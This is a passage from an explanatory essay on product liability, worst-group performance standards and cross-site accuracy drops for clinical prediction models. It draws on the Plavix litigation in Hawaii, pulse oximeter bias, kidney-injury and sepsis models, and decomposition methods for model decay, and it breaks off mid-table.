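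If section 6(c) applied to the sepsis alert, the company would defeat a design-defect claim. Informed doctors at the nine hospitals would still choose the alert, because it catches 20 more of their septic patients a year. The result would be the same even if it caught only ten at the cancer centre. The rule almost guarantees that a product that fails only in some populations does not have a design defect.

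The Nebraska Supreme Court rejected the rule in section 6(c) in *Freeman v. Hoffman-La Roche* (2000), a case about the acne drug Accutane. It found that the rule lacked support in earlier cases and was too rigid, since a drug could be useful to one class of patients and still be badly designed for others. The court kept a test based on consumer expectations and allowed makers of unavoidably unsafe drugs to raise a defence case by case. Georgia's Court of Appeals also declined to adopt the rule, in *Bryant v. Hoffmann-La Roche* (2003).

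In *Is There a Design Defect in the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability?* (2000), the legal scholar George Conk criticised the rule, arguing that makers can sometimes design medical products more safely. One of his examples was the clotting factor used to treat haemophilia, which infected many patients with viruses before manufacturers began inactivating the viruses. The product had been useful to patients all along, so section 6(c) could have protected the dangerous version even if a safer one was feasible.

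These objections are stronger for software. A company can change a cutoff for cancer patients far more easily than a chemist can change a molecule that harms some of the people who take it. The argument that doctors will choose the right patients is also weaker, because a hospital-wide alert scores everyone without a doctor prescribing it. At the cancer centre, nobody knew that the software performed worse for people with cancer. Section 6(c) may not cover some alerts anyway, since it covers devices that can legally be sold only on prescription, and some software for clinicians is not legally a device.

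### Whether software is a product

An American patient may have to persuade the court that a sepsis alert is a product before any of these tests applies. The Restatement defines a product mainly as tangible personal property, and courts have traditionally left information and ideas to other areas of law. The new European directive avoids this dispute because its definition of a product explicitly includes software.

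In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court considered an algorithm that New Jersey judges used to estimate the risk of releasing people before trial. A mother sued its developer after a man who had been released killed her son. The court held that the algorithm was not a product under New Jersey law, because it was neither tangible nor distributed commercially. A sepsis alert also gives a professional an estimate of risk, but the company sells the alert commercially.

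More recent rulings have been more favorable to injured people. In 2023, a federal judge in California hearing litigation over social media and children examined the platforms feature by feature instead of asking whether a whole app is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a chatbot proceed where they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas it expressed. That was an early ruling on whether the case could proceed, and neither decision settles how courts will treat predictions for clinicians. A patient suing over the alert would have a better chance challenging its cutoff or its handling of missing data than challenging a single wrong estimate as bad information.

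### Plavix in Hawaii

Hawaii's case against the makers of Plavix is probably the closest precedent for a product that works less well in some populations, but it avoided most of these questions. Plavix helps prevent blood clots. The liver has to convert it into its active form, partly with an enzyme called CYP2C19. Some people inherit versions of the enzyme that do this poorly, and these versions are more common in people of Asian and Pacific Islander descent, who make up much of Hawaii's population. An expert for the state estimated that Asian people have a 15% chance of inheriting two weak copies.

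The people in the main trials were often quite different. According to the Supreme Court of Hawaiʻi's *State of Hawaiʻi, ex rel. Holly T. Shikada vs. Bristol-Myers Squibb Company* (2023), the CURE trial enrolled 12,562 patients, of whom 82% were white and 2% were Asian. Adding Plavix to aspirin there reduced the risk of heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death by 20%. In a trial of more than 45,000 patients in China, the reduction in heart problems was 9%.

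The state's expert took this as evidence that Plavix worked less well for Chinese patients. A doctor testifying for the companies replied that the trials used different methods, so nobody could attribute the gap to ethnicity. In another trial, the Asian patients on Plavix had the lowest rate of deaths, heart attacks and strokes. The evidence that some people's bodies activate less of the drug was therefore much stronger than the evidence that they suffer more heart attacks as a result.

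#### What the makers knew

Bristol-Myers Squibb and Sanofi had early signs that the response to Plavix varied. In 1994 a researcher identified the main weak version of the enzyme CYP2C19 and found poor metabolism about five times as common in Asian populations as in white ones. In 1997 the companies proposed a label sentence that listed CYP2C19 among the enzymes involved in metabolizing the drug, but the FDA did not allow it. In 1998 they pooled their early trials and found that 32% of patients had a weak response on one test and 8.5% on other tests. The companies did not send this analysis to the FDA until 2005.

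Internal records were more damaging to the companies. In 2002 a joint committee refused to fund research on resistance to aspirin, partly because it "could open the door to 'clopidogrel nonresponders'" (clopidogrel is sold as Plavix). An executive wrote in 2003 that Sanofi opposed further work on resistance because of the "potential negative marketing implications". The companies said they had turned down studies because of the studies' size and design, and that scientists had long believed another enzyme mattered more.

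The FDA added information about poor responders to the label in 2009 and moved it into a boxed warning, the agency's most prominent kind, in 2010. In 2016 it revised the boxed warning to remove the statement that these patients have worse outcomes.

#### The penalties and the settlement

Hawaii sued in 2014 under its law against unfair or deceptive business practices. After a trial in 2020, a judge ordered the companies to pay $834 million. The state's supreme court vacated the penalty in 2023 because the judge had decided before the trial that the missing information mattered to consumers. That decision had prevented the companies from showing that Hawaii's doctors and patients kept using Plavix as before after the boxed warning appeared. The supreme court sent the deception claim back for a new trial but upheld the finding that the companies had acted unfairly.

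It also rejected the argument that FDA approval of the label protected the companies. The FDA had never specifically authorised them to leave out what they learned later, and the case was about their conduct as well as the label's wording. In 2024, after the second trial, a judge set the penalty at $916 million. The companies settled with the state for $700 million in 2025.

Hawaii did not have to prove that Plavix was badly designed, which would have been hard under section 6(c) because many patients plainly benefit from the drug. The state also did not have to identify a patient whose heart attack a different drug would have prevented. This made the case easier to bring than a product liability claim, but a penalty goes to the state rather than to injured patients.

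A similar case against the sepsis company would focus on its 30 septic patients with cancer. The company knew the alert had missed half of them, but sold it for all adult inpatients without telling the hospitals. If its emails showed that managers had cancelled a larger study for fear of losing sales to cancer centres, the case would closely resemble the Plavix one. A developer that had never calculated results for cancer patients would be harder to penalise, although its customers would know just as little. The state might also struggle to apply a consumer law, because the company made its claims to hospitals and the patients may never have heard of the alert.

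## The view that a system should be judged by the group it serves worst

Only 2% of the patients in the main trial of Plavix were Asian, so the trial's average result would have been almost the same however well the drug worked for them. Under a minimum standard for every group, poor results in Asian patients would count against the drug even if the average was good. Section 6(c) of the Restatement protects the design of a medical product that is good for at least one class of patients. The worst-group standard is nearly the opposite, because it rejects a system that does badly enough for even one group.

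### Why an average may not be enough

Averages can hide harm to a few people. *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset*, a review of prediction models, mentions a randomised trial of kidney-injury alerts at several hospitals. The alerts brought no benefit overall and may have done harm at some of the hospitals.

Patients also have little chance to protect themselves. Someone who arrives at a hospital with sepsis does not know which sepsis alert the hospital uses, and could hardly go elsewhere if they did. The people who lose from a tool are often not the people who gain from it, and nobody asked for their consent.

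The third argument is that a shortage of data about a group can both cause a weakness in the model and hide it from the developer. If the group is rare in the developer's records, the model has few examples to learn from and the developer has few cases to test it on.

### The standard as a formula

A loss is a number for how badly a model does on a patient. For a sepsis alert, it could be 1 for each septic patient the alert misses and 0 for each one it catches. The expected loss in a group is then the share of its septic patients that the alert misses. The two standards combine the groups differently:

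average loss = the sum, over all groups, of (group's share of patients × expected loss in the group)

worst-group loss = the largest expected loss in any group on the list

A system passes the worst-group standard if its loss on the group it serves worst stays within a set limit. In the sepsis company's test, the alert missed 19% of the 970 septic patients without cancer and 50% of the 30 with it, for an average loss of 20%. If the limit is 40%, the share that staff miss on their own, the alert fails the standard although its average loss is within the limit. Even if it had missed all 30 patients with cancer, the average would have risen to only 21.5%.

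*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts (2019)* uses the worst-group loss as a training target. The paper shows that a limit on this loss also applies to every possible mix of the listed groups, because the worst mix is always the worst group alone. The alert should therefore miss no more than half of a hospital's septic patients, whatever share of them have cancer. A developer could promise this limit to hospitals it has never seen, as long as the alert does equally well on a given group at every hospital.

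Requiring a minimum level of performance in every group is different from requiring equal performance across groups. An alert that missed 45% of septic patients in every group would perform equally across groups but fail the 40% limit, while one that missed 10% in one group and 30% in another would pass.

### A kidney model built on veterans' records

In 2019, Google's subsidiary DeepMind published a model that predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, up to 48 hours ahead. DeepMind built it from the records of 703,782 US veterans. The model caught 56.0% of episodes in men and 44.8% in women. The overall figure was 55.8%, almost the same as the men's, because women made up only about 6% of the patients. Fierce Biotech's *'Troubling' study finds Google's kidney disease-predicting AI performs worse in women* quotes the developers acknowledging that performance was lower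 for women.

DeepMind did not release the model, so a University of Michigan team built an approximation, described in Cao (2024), *Development and Validation of Transportable, Clinically Applicable and Scalable Machine Learning Models*. The team trained 160 decision trees on records from 118 veterans' hospitals and tested them on other veterans and on Michigan patients, half of whom were women. The team then added ten trees trained on Michigan patients and tested the model again. The table gives AUROCs for severe injury, defined as a blood marker of kidney function more than tripling or reaching a very high level, or the patient needing dialysis.

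| Patients and model | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans, original model | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Veterans, updated model | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| Michigan, original model | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Michigan, updated model | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The update improved the model's performance on women at Michigan but not on female veterans. If the model had done worse on women only because it had seen too few of them, the update should have helped with both groups. The team also picked out Michigan women who resembled the female veterans in age, race, kidney disease and heart failure, and the updated model did about as well on them as on other Michigan women. Cao thinks it more likely that the veterans' hospitals care for women differently.

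The evidence for this is weak. Only 94 women in all the veterans' records developed severe injury, and the test set contained a fifth of the patients, so the women's result is probably based on about 20 cases. Its confidence interval, 0.65 to 0.77 for the original model, treats every six-hourly prediction as a separate case, so it is too narrow. The fall from 0.71 to 0.69 could easily be due to chance, though the update clearly did not improve results for female veterans as it did at Michigan.

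The gap between women and men also depends on the outcome measured. For kidney injury of any severity, the original model's AUROC was 0.79 for female veterans and 0.82 for male ones, and at Michigan it did slightly better on women. A developer who reported only that outcome would have shown little disadvantage for women. The Michigan results come from a reconstruction with fewer inputs and a lower overall AUROC than DeepMind's comparable version, so they do not measure how DeepMind's own model treats women with severe injury. They also do not measure harm to patients, since the veterans' hospitals had not put DeepMind's model into use.

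### Pulse oximeters and skin colour

Pulse oximeters, which are much older than today's AI models, show how long a badly served group can wait for a minimum standard. An oximeter clips onto a finger and uses light to estimate how much oxygen the blood carries. Medical staff usually rely on this estimate because the exact measurement requires blood from an artery. The estimate is less accurate on darker skin, which can lead staff to miss dangerously low oxygen. Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines* summarises an article by Michael Lipnick and other doctors, who note that the first reports of the problem appeared nearly 40 years ago.

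In 2013 the FDA recommended, but did not require, that manufacturers test oximeters on people with a range of skin tones. Researchers at Johns Hopkins later searched the FDA's clearance summaries for 17 terms relating to race, ethnicity or skin colour. According to Sleep Review, a trade magazine, 4.1% of summaries from before the recommendation contained at least one of the terms, compared with 25% of those since 2016. Some manufacturers may have run tests that their summaries leave out, but a hospital could not tell this from reading a summary.

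In January 2025 the FDA published a stronger draft, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*. It asks manufacturers to show that their devices are comparably accurate across skin tones, which they would classify using a printed colour scale. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA also wants makers of oximeters already on sale to re-examine them, and plans to list online those that perform equally well across skin tones. The draft does not cover oximeters sold for general wellness, including many sold in pharmacies.

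The FDA expects some existing oximeters to meet the new criteria without significant changes. If so, better accuracy on dark skin was already possible, but hospitals could not tell which ones had it.

Almost two years later, the draft is still not final, and even a final version would not bind manufacturers. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed the topic only as "under construction". In October 2026, Taylor reported that finalising the guidance was a second-tier priority for the agency in fiscal 2027.

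Some manufacturers have acted anyway. Medtronic has received clearance for a processor designed to give more consistent readings across skin tones. *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor* (Pennic, 2026) reports a root-mean-square error, a measure of the typical distance from the true value, of 1.6% across diverse skin tones. A single figure like this can be an average across groups with different errors, so a buyer needs the figure for each skin tone. If 15% of readings came from people with dark skin and had an error of 3 points, while the rest had an error of 1.2, the pooled error would also be 1.6.

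### Choosing the groups

Under this view, the verdict depends on which groups are checked. The audit of version 2 of Epic's sepsis model covered age, sex, race and ethnicity but not cancer, and the company's alert might pass on all four. A developer could also leave out a group after seeing that group's results.

Developers can choose which groups to check in advance on reasonable grounds. Doctors can name conditions and treatments that change what a model's inputs mean, as chemotherapy does for white-cell counts, and US non-discrimination rules already cover traits such as race and sex. But no list can include every group, since ten yes-or-no traits produce 1,024 combinations, and most developers would have few or no septic patients in many of them.

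Small samples can also make a product look worse for some group than it is. Suppose an alert truly catches 80% of septic patients in each of 20 groups, and the company tests it on 30 septic patients per group. There is about a 70% chance that, through bad luck, the alert will catch 67% or less of the patients tested in at least one group. A regulator that acted on the worst result would often punish a sound product.

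This objection is a good reason to ask for more evidence when a developer tests many groups, but it does not account for the sepsis alert's poor result. If all 20 groups in that search had a true sensitivity of 80%, the chance that the alert would catch 15 or fewer of 30 cases in any of them would be below 1 in 200. When a group has too few cases to judge, the developer should record the result as "unknown" and either collect more cases or tell buyers about the gap.

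The same shortage makes it hard to train a model for its worst group. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* shows that a large neural network can do well on a small group's training cases and badly on new ones unless the developer limits how closely it fits the training data. *Trustworthy Machine Learning (2023)*, a textbook, adds that a group with many wrong labels can distort the training. Cancer patients might be such a group, because sepsis is hard to distinguish from their other illnesses. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty (2025)* proposes training the model for a range of possible data within each group, since the sample may be unrepresentative. But if the range is very wide, the model is trained for patients who are unlikely to exist.

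### When a minimum makes other patients worse off

Withdrawing the sepsis alert from all ten hospitals would protect the cancer centre's patients but reduce the number of septic patients caught each year from 770 to 600. Few people would want a rule that led to this. Lipnick and the other doctors similarly welcome the FDA's draft on oximeters but warn that, without changes, it could cause unintended harm.

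The objection is strongest against rules that demand equality, because a developer can meet them by making a model worse for the groups it serves well. Doing that does not help a developer meet a minimum. A minimum also does not require the developer to do the most it can for the worst-served group. Compared with lowering the alert's cutoff for cancer patients, retraining it on more of them would catch five more septic patients a year at the cancer centre but 22 fewer across all ten hospitals. A developer who cared only about the worst-served patients would choose the retrained alert. Under a minimum of 60 at the centre, both versions pass, so the developer can choose the one that catches more patients overall.

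The judgment depends heavily on the minimum performance required for each group. A regulator that required 70% sensitivity for every group would block an alert that raised the share of septic cancer patients identified from 60% to 65%. It makes more sense to compare each group's care with the care it would get without the tool, although this sets a low minimum for groups that already receive poor care. If staff alone identified only 30% of septic cancer patients, an alert that raised this to 35% would pass. Hospitals would have good reason to use that alert, but its performance would still be unsatisfactory because it would miss most cases.

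### Corrections that do not carry over

A developer might improve results for the worst-served group on its own data and reasonably expect the improvement to hold elsewhere. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, using 3,456 models trained on chest X-rays from Boston to detect four findings, such as an enlarged heart. They compared error rates by age, race, sex, and sex and race together. With ordinary training, the models missed enlarged hearts about 20 percentage points more often in one age group than in another. Several correction methods closed such gaps in Boston with little loss of overall accuracy.

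The researchers then ran the models on X-rays from Spain, Vietnam and other parts of the United States. Models that were more accurate overall in Boston were generally more accurate elsewhere too. Fairness was much less predictable. In five of the 16 combinations of finding and trait, the models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger ones elsewhere, and in three more the link was positive but weak.

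An earlier version of the study, *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023), tracks one model in the other direction, from Stanford to Boston. In the Stanford data, the model misclassified ill men and ill women as healthy at almost the same rate. In Boston, that rate was 3.9 percentage points higher for women and 0.8 points higher for men. No test at Stanford would have revealed this gap. The researchers conclude that a developer's assurance of fairness does not guarantee fairness at a new site.

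They also found a partial remedy. Models whose internal features encoded the least information about patients' demographic traits had smaller gaps at new sites, on average, than the models that had been fairest at the original site. This remedy would not suit the sepsis alert, which has to take a patient's cancer into account to interpret a white-cell count correctly. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues explain in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (2022) that no single remedy is likely to work everywhere, because success depends on how the data have changed, and real changes are often more complicated than the methods assume.

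These findings weaken the claim that a limit on worst-group loss covers every mix of patients, because error rates within a group can change from site to site. Results by group from the developer's test are still useful because they can show that a system performs badly for a group, as with the 30 cancer patients. But good results do not prove that the system will perform well for that group at the next hospital.

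### Groups found at every site, and sites with unusual patients

Women at the veterans' hospitals were a small minority spread over 118 sites, and few of those sites could have measured the model's accuracy for women alone. When a group is this spread out, someone who can pool the records, such as the developer, has to find the weakness. The remedy usually belongs in the shared product, for example more training data, a different cutoff for the group, or a warning to every customer.

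A hospital whose whole population differs from the one the model was built on can test the model on its own patients, choose its own cutoff, retune the model or leave it off, without changing anything for other hospitals. *Cross-site transportability of an explainable artificial intelligence model for acute kidney injury* describes a kidney model built at one health system and tested at five others. One had significantly more African American patients than the original system and another had more Asian patients. Three had older patients, and all five had less kidney injury. Correcting the model for any single group would be a poor response to so many differences.

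The two kinds of problem can overlap. The updated kidney model did well on women at Michigan and badly on female veterans, so "women" is too broad a description of the group it fails. The original model's performance also varied widely between the veterans' hospitals, with an AUROC for kidney injury of any severity that ranged from 0.62 to 0.99, although small numbers probably account for some of that. Results need to be broken down by both sex and hospital to show both the poor performance on female veterans and the variation between hospitals.

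### The ten hospitals and their cancer patients

The sepsis alert fails the worst-group standard if cancer patients are on the list. It catches half of the cancer patients who have sepsis, while staff alone would catch 60%. The alert then fails at all ten hospitals, including the nine where it was suitable under the place-of-use standard.

Each of those nine hospitals has about three septic patients with cancer a year. If staff without the alert do as well on these patients as on others, the nine hospitals together catch two or three fewer of them a year because of the alert. No hospital would notice such a small loss among its 80 catches, and each would need ten years to collect as many cases as the company had in its test.

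The company is therefore responsible for the weakness, even if the cancer centre was also wrong to switch on the alert without testing it. The company does not have to withdraw the product, because with a lower cutoff for cancer patients, the centre would catch more cases than its staff catch alone, and the other hospitals would keep their gains. Until the company has made that change and checked it at more than one hospital, it should tell all ten hospitals to keep watching their cancer patients as closely as they would without the alert.

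## Whether a drop in accuracy comes from the model, the patients or the measurement

The sepsis company could answer that its alert is no worse at the cancer centre than in the company's own test. The alert caught about half of the septic patients with cancer in both places, and the centre has far more of them. The company could therefore argue that the fall from 80% to 50% comes from the patients, and that a fall in accuracy should count against the developer only if it comes from the model.

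Whether the cause of the drop matters depends on the standard. A hospital deciding whether to switch the alert on needs only the result on its own patients. People who ask whether the product is defective usually want to know the cause as well, because a developer can be held responsible for its model but hardly for which patients come to a hospital. The drop may also come mostly from the hospital measuring accuracy differently from the developer, rather than from the model or the patients.

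### Splitting the drop in two

Suppose a model is wrong about 10% of patients with simple cases and 30% of patients with complex ones. In the developer's test, 80% of patients had simple cases, but at a new site only 40% do.

| | Simple patients | Complex patients | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's test | 80% of patients, 10% error | 20% of patients, 30% error | 14% |
| Site, if each type has the same error as in the test | 40% of patients, 10% error | 60% of patients, 30% error | 22% |
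| Site, as observed | 40% of patients, 12% error | 60% of patients, 37% error | 27% |

Error rises by 13 points, from 14% to 27%. The change in case mix accounts for 8 of those points, since error would have risen to 22% even if the model had done as well as before on each type of patient. The other 5 points must have another cause.

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, give the general form:

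E₁[ℓ] − E₀[ℓ] = (E₁[Z₀] − E₀[Z₀]) + E₁[Z₁ − Z₀]

Here ℓ is the error on a patient, E₀ is the average over the test's patients, and E₁ is the average over the site's patients. Z₀ is the expected error for a patient with given traits in the test, and Z₁ is the same at the site. The first part, 22 − 14 = 8 in the example, is the effect of covariate shift, in which the patients' traits differ. The second part, 27 − 22 = 5, is the effect of a changed relation between traits and outcome.

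The identity always holds, but one could also divide the 13 points by changing the error rates first and the patients second. With the site's error rates and the test's patients, overall error would be 17% (0.8 × 12% + 0.2 × 37%), so the changed relation would account for only 3 points and the patients for 10. A company defending its model would prefer this order. Anyone who quotes such a split should say which order they used.

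A breakdown of the average drop in accuracy can hide a large loss in one group, so the method that Singh and colleagues propose also tests whether any group above a minimum size has lost more than a set amount of accuracy. The user chooses both limits in advance. If the method finds such a group, it looks for the traits that could explain the loss. A change in case mix and a changed relation may harm different groups and may need different repairs.

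### Patients the test never included

The calculation needs a test error rate for every type of patient at the site. If a fifth of the site's patients had received organ transplants and the test had included none, there would be no such rate for them. Nobody could then tell whether the model does worse on transplant patients at this site than elsewhere.

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, deal with this by comparing error rates only among patients found in both populations. They train a second model to guess which population each person came from. People whom it cannot place with confidence count as shared, and the researchers reweight both sets of data to resemble this shared population. Their example is a model that predicts whether people have a job. It was 70% accurate in West Virginia, which supplied its training data, and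 61% accurate in Maryland. They divide a drop of this kind into three parts, each with its own remedy:

- Maryland may have more of the people who were already hard to predict in West Virginia. The developer can retrain the model on the old data and give those people more weight.
- People of the same kind may have different chances of having a job in the two states. The developer probably needs new data from Maryland, or new inputs that account for the difference.
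- Maryland may have people of kinds that were rare or absent in West Virginia. The developer has to go and collect data on them.

The second part of the drop may have causes other than the model. Cai and colleagues list measurement errors, changes in people's behaviour and unrecorded factors among the possibilities. The split can account only for the traits it includes, so if the complex patients at the new site are sicker than those in the test and the records do not show it, the extra 5 points will look like a changed relation although they come from the patients.

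A hospital cannot directly check why accuracy dropped, because it cannot change the patients while holding fixed the relation between their traits and their outcomes. Researchers can do this in a simulation. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) uses the real traits of patients in American intensive care units but simulates their outcomes, so the true error is known at each hospital. One hospital's patients are younger than those at the hospital that supplied the training data, and another's are older.

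### Heart models tested on patients who were too alike

Case mix can change a model's AUROC even when all its risk estimates are correct. Suppose half of the patients at one hospital have a 2% risk of a heart attack and half have a 38% risk, while at another hospital half have a 10% risk and half have a 30% risk. One patient in five has a heart attack at both hospitals. A model that gives every patient exactly the right risk would have an AUROC of 0.78 at the first hospital and 0.66 at the second.

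Gulati, Upshaw and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Cardiovascular Disease Clinical Prediction Models*, separated the effect of the model from the effect of the mix of patients (case mix). They ran 158 external tests of 104 models, using patients from clinical trials, who tend to be more alike than ordinary patients. For each test, they calculated the AUROC the model would have reached if all its predicted risks had been correct for the new patients. The fall from the developer's figure to this benchmark is due to case mix, and any further fall is due to the model.

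| Median AUROC | Developer's data | Benchmark for the new patients | Observed in the new patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tests | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| New patients closely related to the developer's | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| New patients only distantly related | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

Subtracting the medians attributes 0.08 of the 0.12 drop, or two thirds, to the patients. This is a rough estimate because 47 of the tests had no developer's figure to compare with, so the medians do not all describe the same tests. Gulati and colleagues' own estimate of about half is the better one to use. Van Calster and colleagues' summary of the study gives only a third, but they seem to have attributed the step from 0.68 to 0.64 to the patients, when it is due to the model.

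The average drop in AUROC covers very different cases. For models of acute coronary syndrome (heart attacks and related emergencies), the AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.70 against a benchmark of 0.71, so almost none of the drop came from the models themselves. The models' share of the drop also depended on how different the two groups of patients were. Clinicians who did not know the developers' results judged how closely each pair of groups was related. The part due to case mix was similar for close and distant pairs, but the part due to the model was about 0.02 for close pairs and 0.06 for distant ones. A developer that sells a model to hospitals unlike its own should therefore expect the model itself to lose accuracy, beyond any harmless drop from a narrower range of patients.

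### Models that recognised the hospital

Some models are accurate at the hospital where they were trained because they have learned features of that hospital that happen to correlate with the disease. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, trained a model on hip X-rays from the Mount Sinai health system in New York. It detected fractures with an AUROC of 0.78. The same image features also identified the scanner model perfectly and predicted fairly well whether a doctor had marked the X-ray as a priority. Without any image, data on how the hospital had handled the patient predicted fracture with an AUROC of 0.89.

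The researchers investigated what the model was relying on by building test sets in which patients with fractures were increasingly similar to those without.

| What the researchers matched | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.78 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also scanner, priority and other hospital data | 0.52 |

After full matching, the model did no better than chance. All of the test sets came from the same health system, so the study did not measure a drop at an outside hospital, but it showed what would probably happen at a hospital that assigns patients to scanners differently. A drop there would appear in the split as a changed relation, and it would be fair to attribute it to the model.

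The developer would find it harder to argue that the problem is inherent in hip X-rays. Badgeley and colleagues ran a similar experiment on another team's model, built on X-rays from an Australian emergency department, and its AUROC stayed at 0.99. This test was less strict because they had fewer traits to match on. The other team also had some advantages. It had twice as many X-rays and a larger share with fractures, and its software first zoomed in on the hip joint and kept the image at a higher resolution.

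A model's accuracy can appear to drop in a new population because the developer's starting figure was wrong. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network in Indiana. A model trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH did no worse in Indiana than at either of those institutions alone. Its AUROC was 0.815 in Indiana, 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. The apparent drop came from comparing the Indiana figure with 0.931, the model's AUROC on new X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH combined.

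The figure of 0.931 was so high because pneumonia was much more common in Mount Sinai's X-rays (34%) than in the NIH's (1.2%). Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, without looking at any of them, gives an AUROC of 0.861. Another model correctly identified which of the two institutions an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time, partly from the metal markers that technicians place beside the patient.

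The researchers then varied the share of X-rays showing pneumonia at Mount Sinai and the NIH while keeping the overall share the same. With 5% at both, the AUROC was 0.739 on X-rays from those two sites and 0.732 on X-rays from Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it rose to 0.899 on X-rays from the two sites and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise, since only 39 of its X-rays showed pneumonia, but the direction is clear enough. The model scored higher on the developer's test by relying on a pattern that made it less accurate elsewhere.

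Labelling also accounted for part of the gap between 34% and 1.2%. The software that labelled Mount Sinai's X-rays counted pneumonia whenever the radiologist had mentioned it as a possibility, a looser rule than the other two used. Experts also disagree about such images. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study in which seven radiologists labelled 100 chest X-rays for pneumonia and all agreed on 52.

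### Comparing like with like at five Dutch hospitals

*Rethinking external validation for the target population* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that tries to separate the patients' effect on accuracy from the model's, one patient at a time. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a patient's data and then tries to rebuild it. An autoencoder trained on the developer's patients rebuilds similar patients' data well and unusual patients' data badly, so the size of its errors shows how unfamiliar a new patient is. The developer can give the trained network to a hospital without sharing any patient records.

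The researchers tried this on 10,693 patients who had received a new aortic valve through a catheter. They trained a model to predict death within 30 days on four hospitals and tested it on the fifth, leaving out each hospital in turn. In the usual comparison, the model looked worse at hospitals 1, 3, 4 and 5 than in its internal test. They then reweighted each test hospital's patients to resemble the training patients. The gap shrank or disappeared at hospitals 1, 3 and 4, which suggests that case mix caused it. The gap largely remained at hospital 5, which suggests that the cause was the model or something unrecorded.

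The evidence about hospital 5 is limited because only about 45 of its 1,672 patients died. Its doctors also reached the heart through the leg artery in 56% of patients, compared with 80% to 95% at the other four hospitals. The model takes the route into account, but not necessarily the reasons for choosing it.

At all five hospitals, predictions were worse for the patients whom the autoencoder found unfamiliar. Some of this may be an effect of the measure used, the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and what happened. The score rises as deaths become more common, even if every predicted risk is right. The best possible score is 0.029 for a group in which everyone has a 3% risk of death, and 0.09 for a group in which everyone has a 10% risk. If unfamiliar patients are also sicker, they will have worse scores under any model.

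When hospital 4 was the outside hospital, error rose slowly as patients became less familiar and then jumped in the most unfamiliar tenth. Azizmalayeri and colleagues conclude that this model is still fit for use at the four hospitals that trained it, as long as software withholds predictions for very unusual patients. That is less reassuring for hospital 4, which has a substantial number of those patients and has to treat them.

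### When the hospital measures something else

The two-way split has no separate part for measurement. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) explains that a change in what clinicians record, and when, looks like both a change in the patients and a change in how the recorded data relate to outcomes, even if the patients and their outcomes are the same as before. A hospital that orders blood tests daily and one that orders them only when clinicians are worried will give a sepsis model very different data on identical patients.

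The definition of the outcome can vary as well as the inputs, and this was the core of the dispute over version 1 of Epic's sepsis model. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, where the Michigan team used clinical criteria, and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The University of Michigan quotes one of its researchers as saying that Epic had built a model to predict sepsis "recognized by clinicians at the time it was recognized by clinicians". Under that definition, a score that rises as the doctor orders antibiotics counts as a success. The Michigan team excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened.

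The choice of sepsis definition could account for much of the gap. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* mentions another test of version 1 that used diagnosis codes to define sepsis and produced an AUROC of 0.83, the top of Epic's range, compared with Michigan's 0.63. But the two tests also had different patients, so the definition doesn't account for all of the 0.20 difference.

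The same study gives a cleaner comparison for version 2, because it applied three definitions of sepsis to the same 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a health system in the Boston area. Of these, 5,832 were septic under Sepsis-3, 2,366 under the definition behind Medicare's quality reports, and 3,881 under the one that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) uses for surveillance. The highest and lowest AUROCs differed by 0.09. Version 2 did best under Medicare's definition, which is close to the criteria Michigan used for version 1, so clinical criteria do not by themselves make a model appear inaccurate.

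The mix of patients in the test matters even more. Two thirds of the encounters at Mass General Brigham were emergency visits by people who then went home, most of whom were easy to tell from septic patients. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC under the Sepsis-3 definition was 0.75 instead of 0.89.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as one prediction, because Version 2 produces a new score every 15 minutes. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* compares two ways of scoring it on 31,951 hospital stays at Tufts Medicine, also in the Boston area. Scoring by patient uses the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began, or the highest of the whole stay for patients who never had it. Scoring by prediction checks at every hour of the stay whether a high score was followed by sepsis in the next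 eight hours. Scoring by patient overstates the model's accuracy because it ignores false alerts that a septic patient set off days earlier, and because half of the patients without sepsis left within five hours, which gave the model little time to raise a false alarm.

| Hospitals and version | How the researchers scored the model | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Mass General Brigham, tuned version 2 | By patient, Medicare definition | 0.94 |
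| | By patient, Sepsis-3 | 0.89 |
| | By patient, CDC definition | 0.85 |
| | By patient, Sepsis-3, admitted from the emergency department only | 0.75 |
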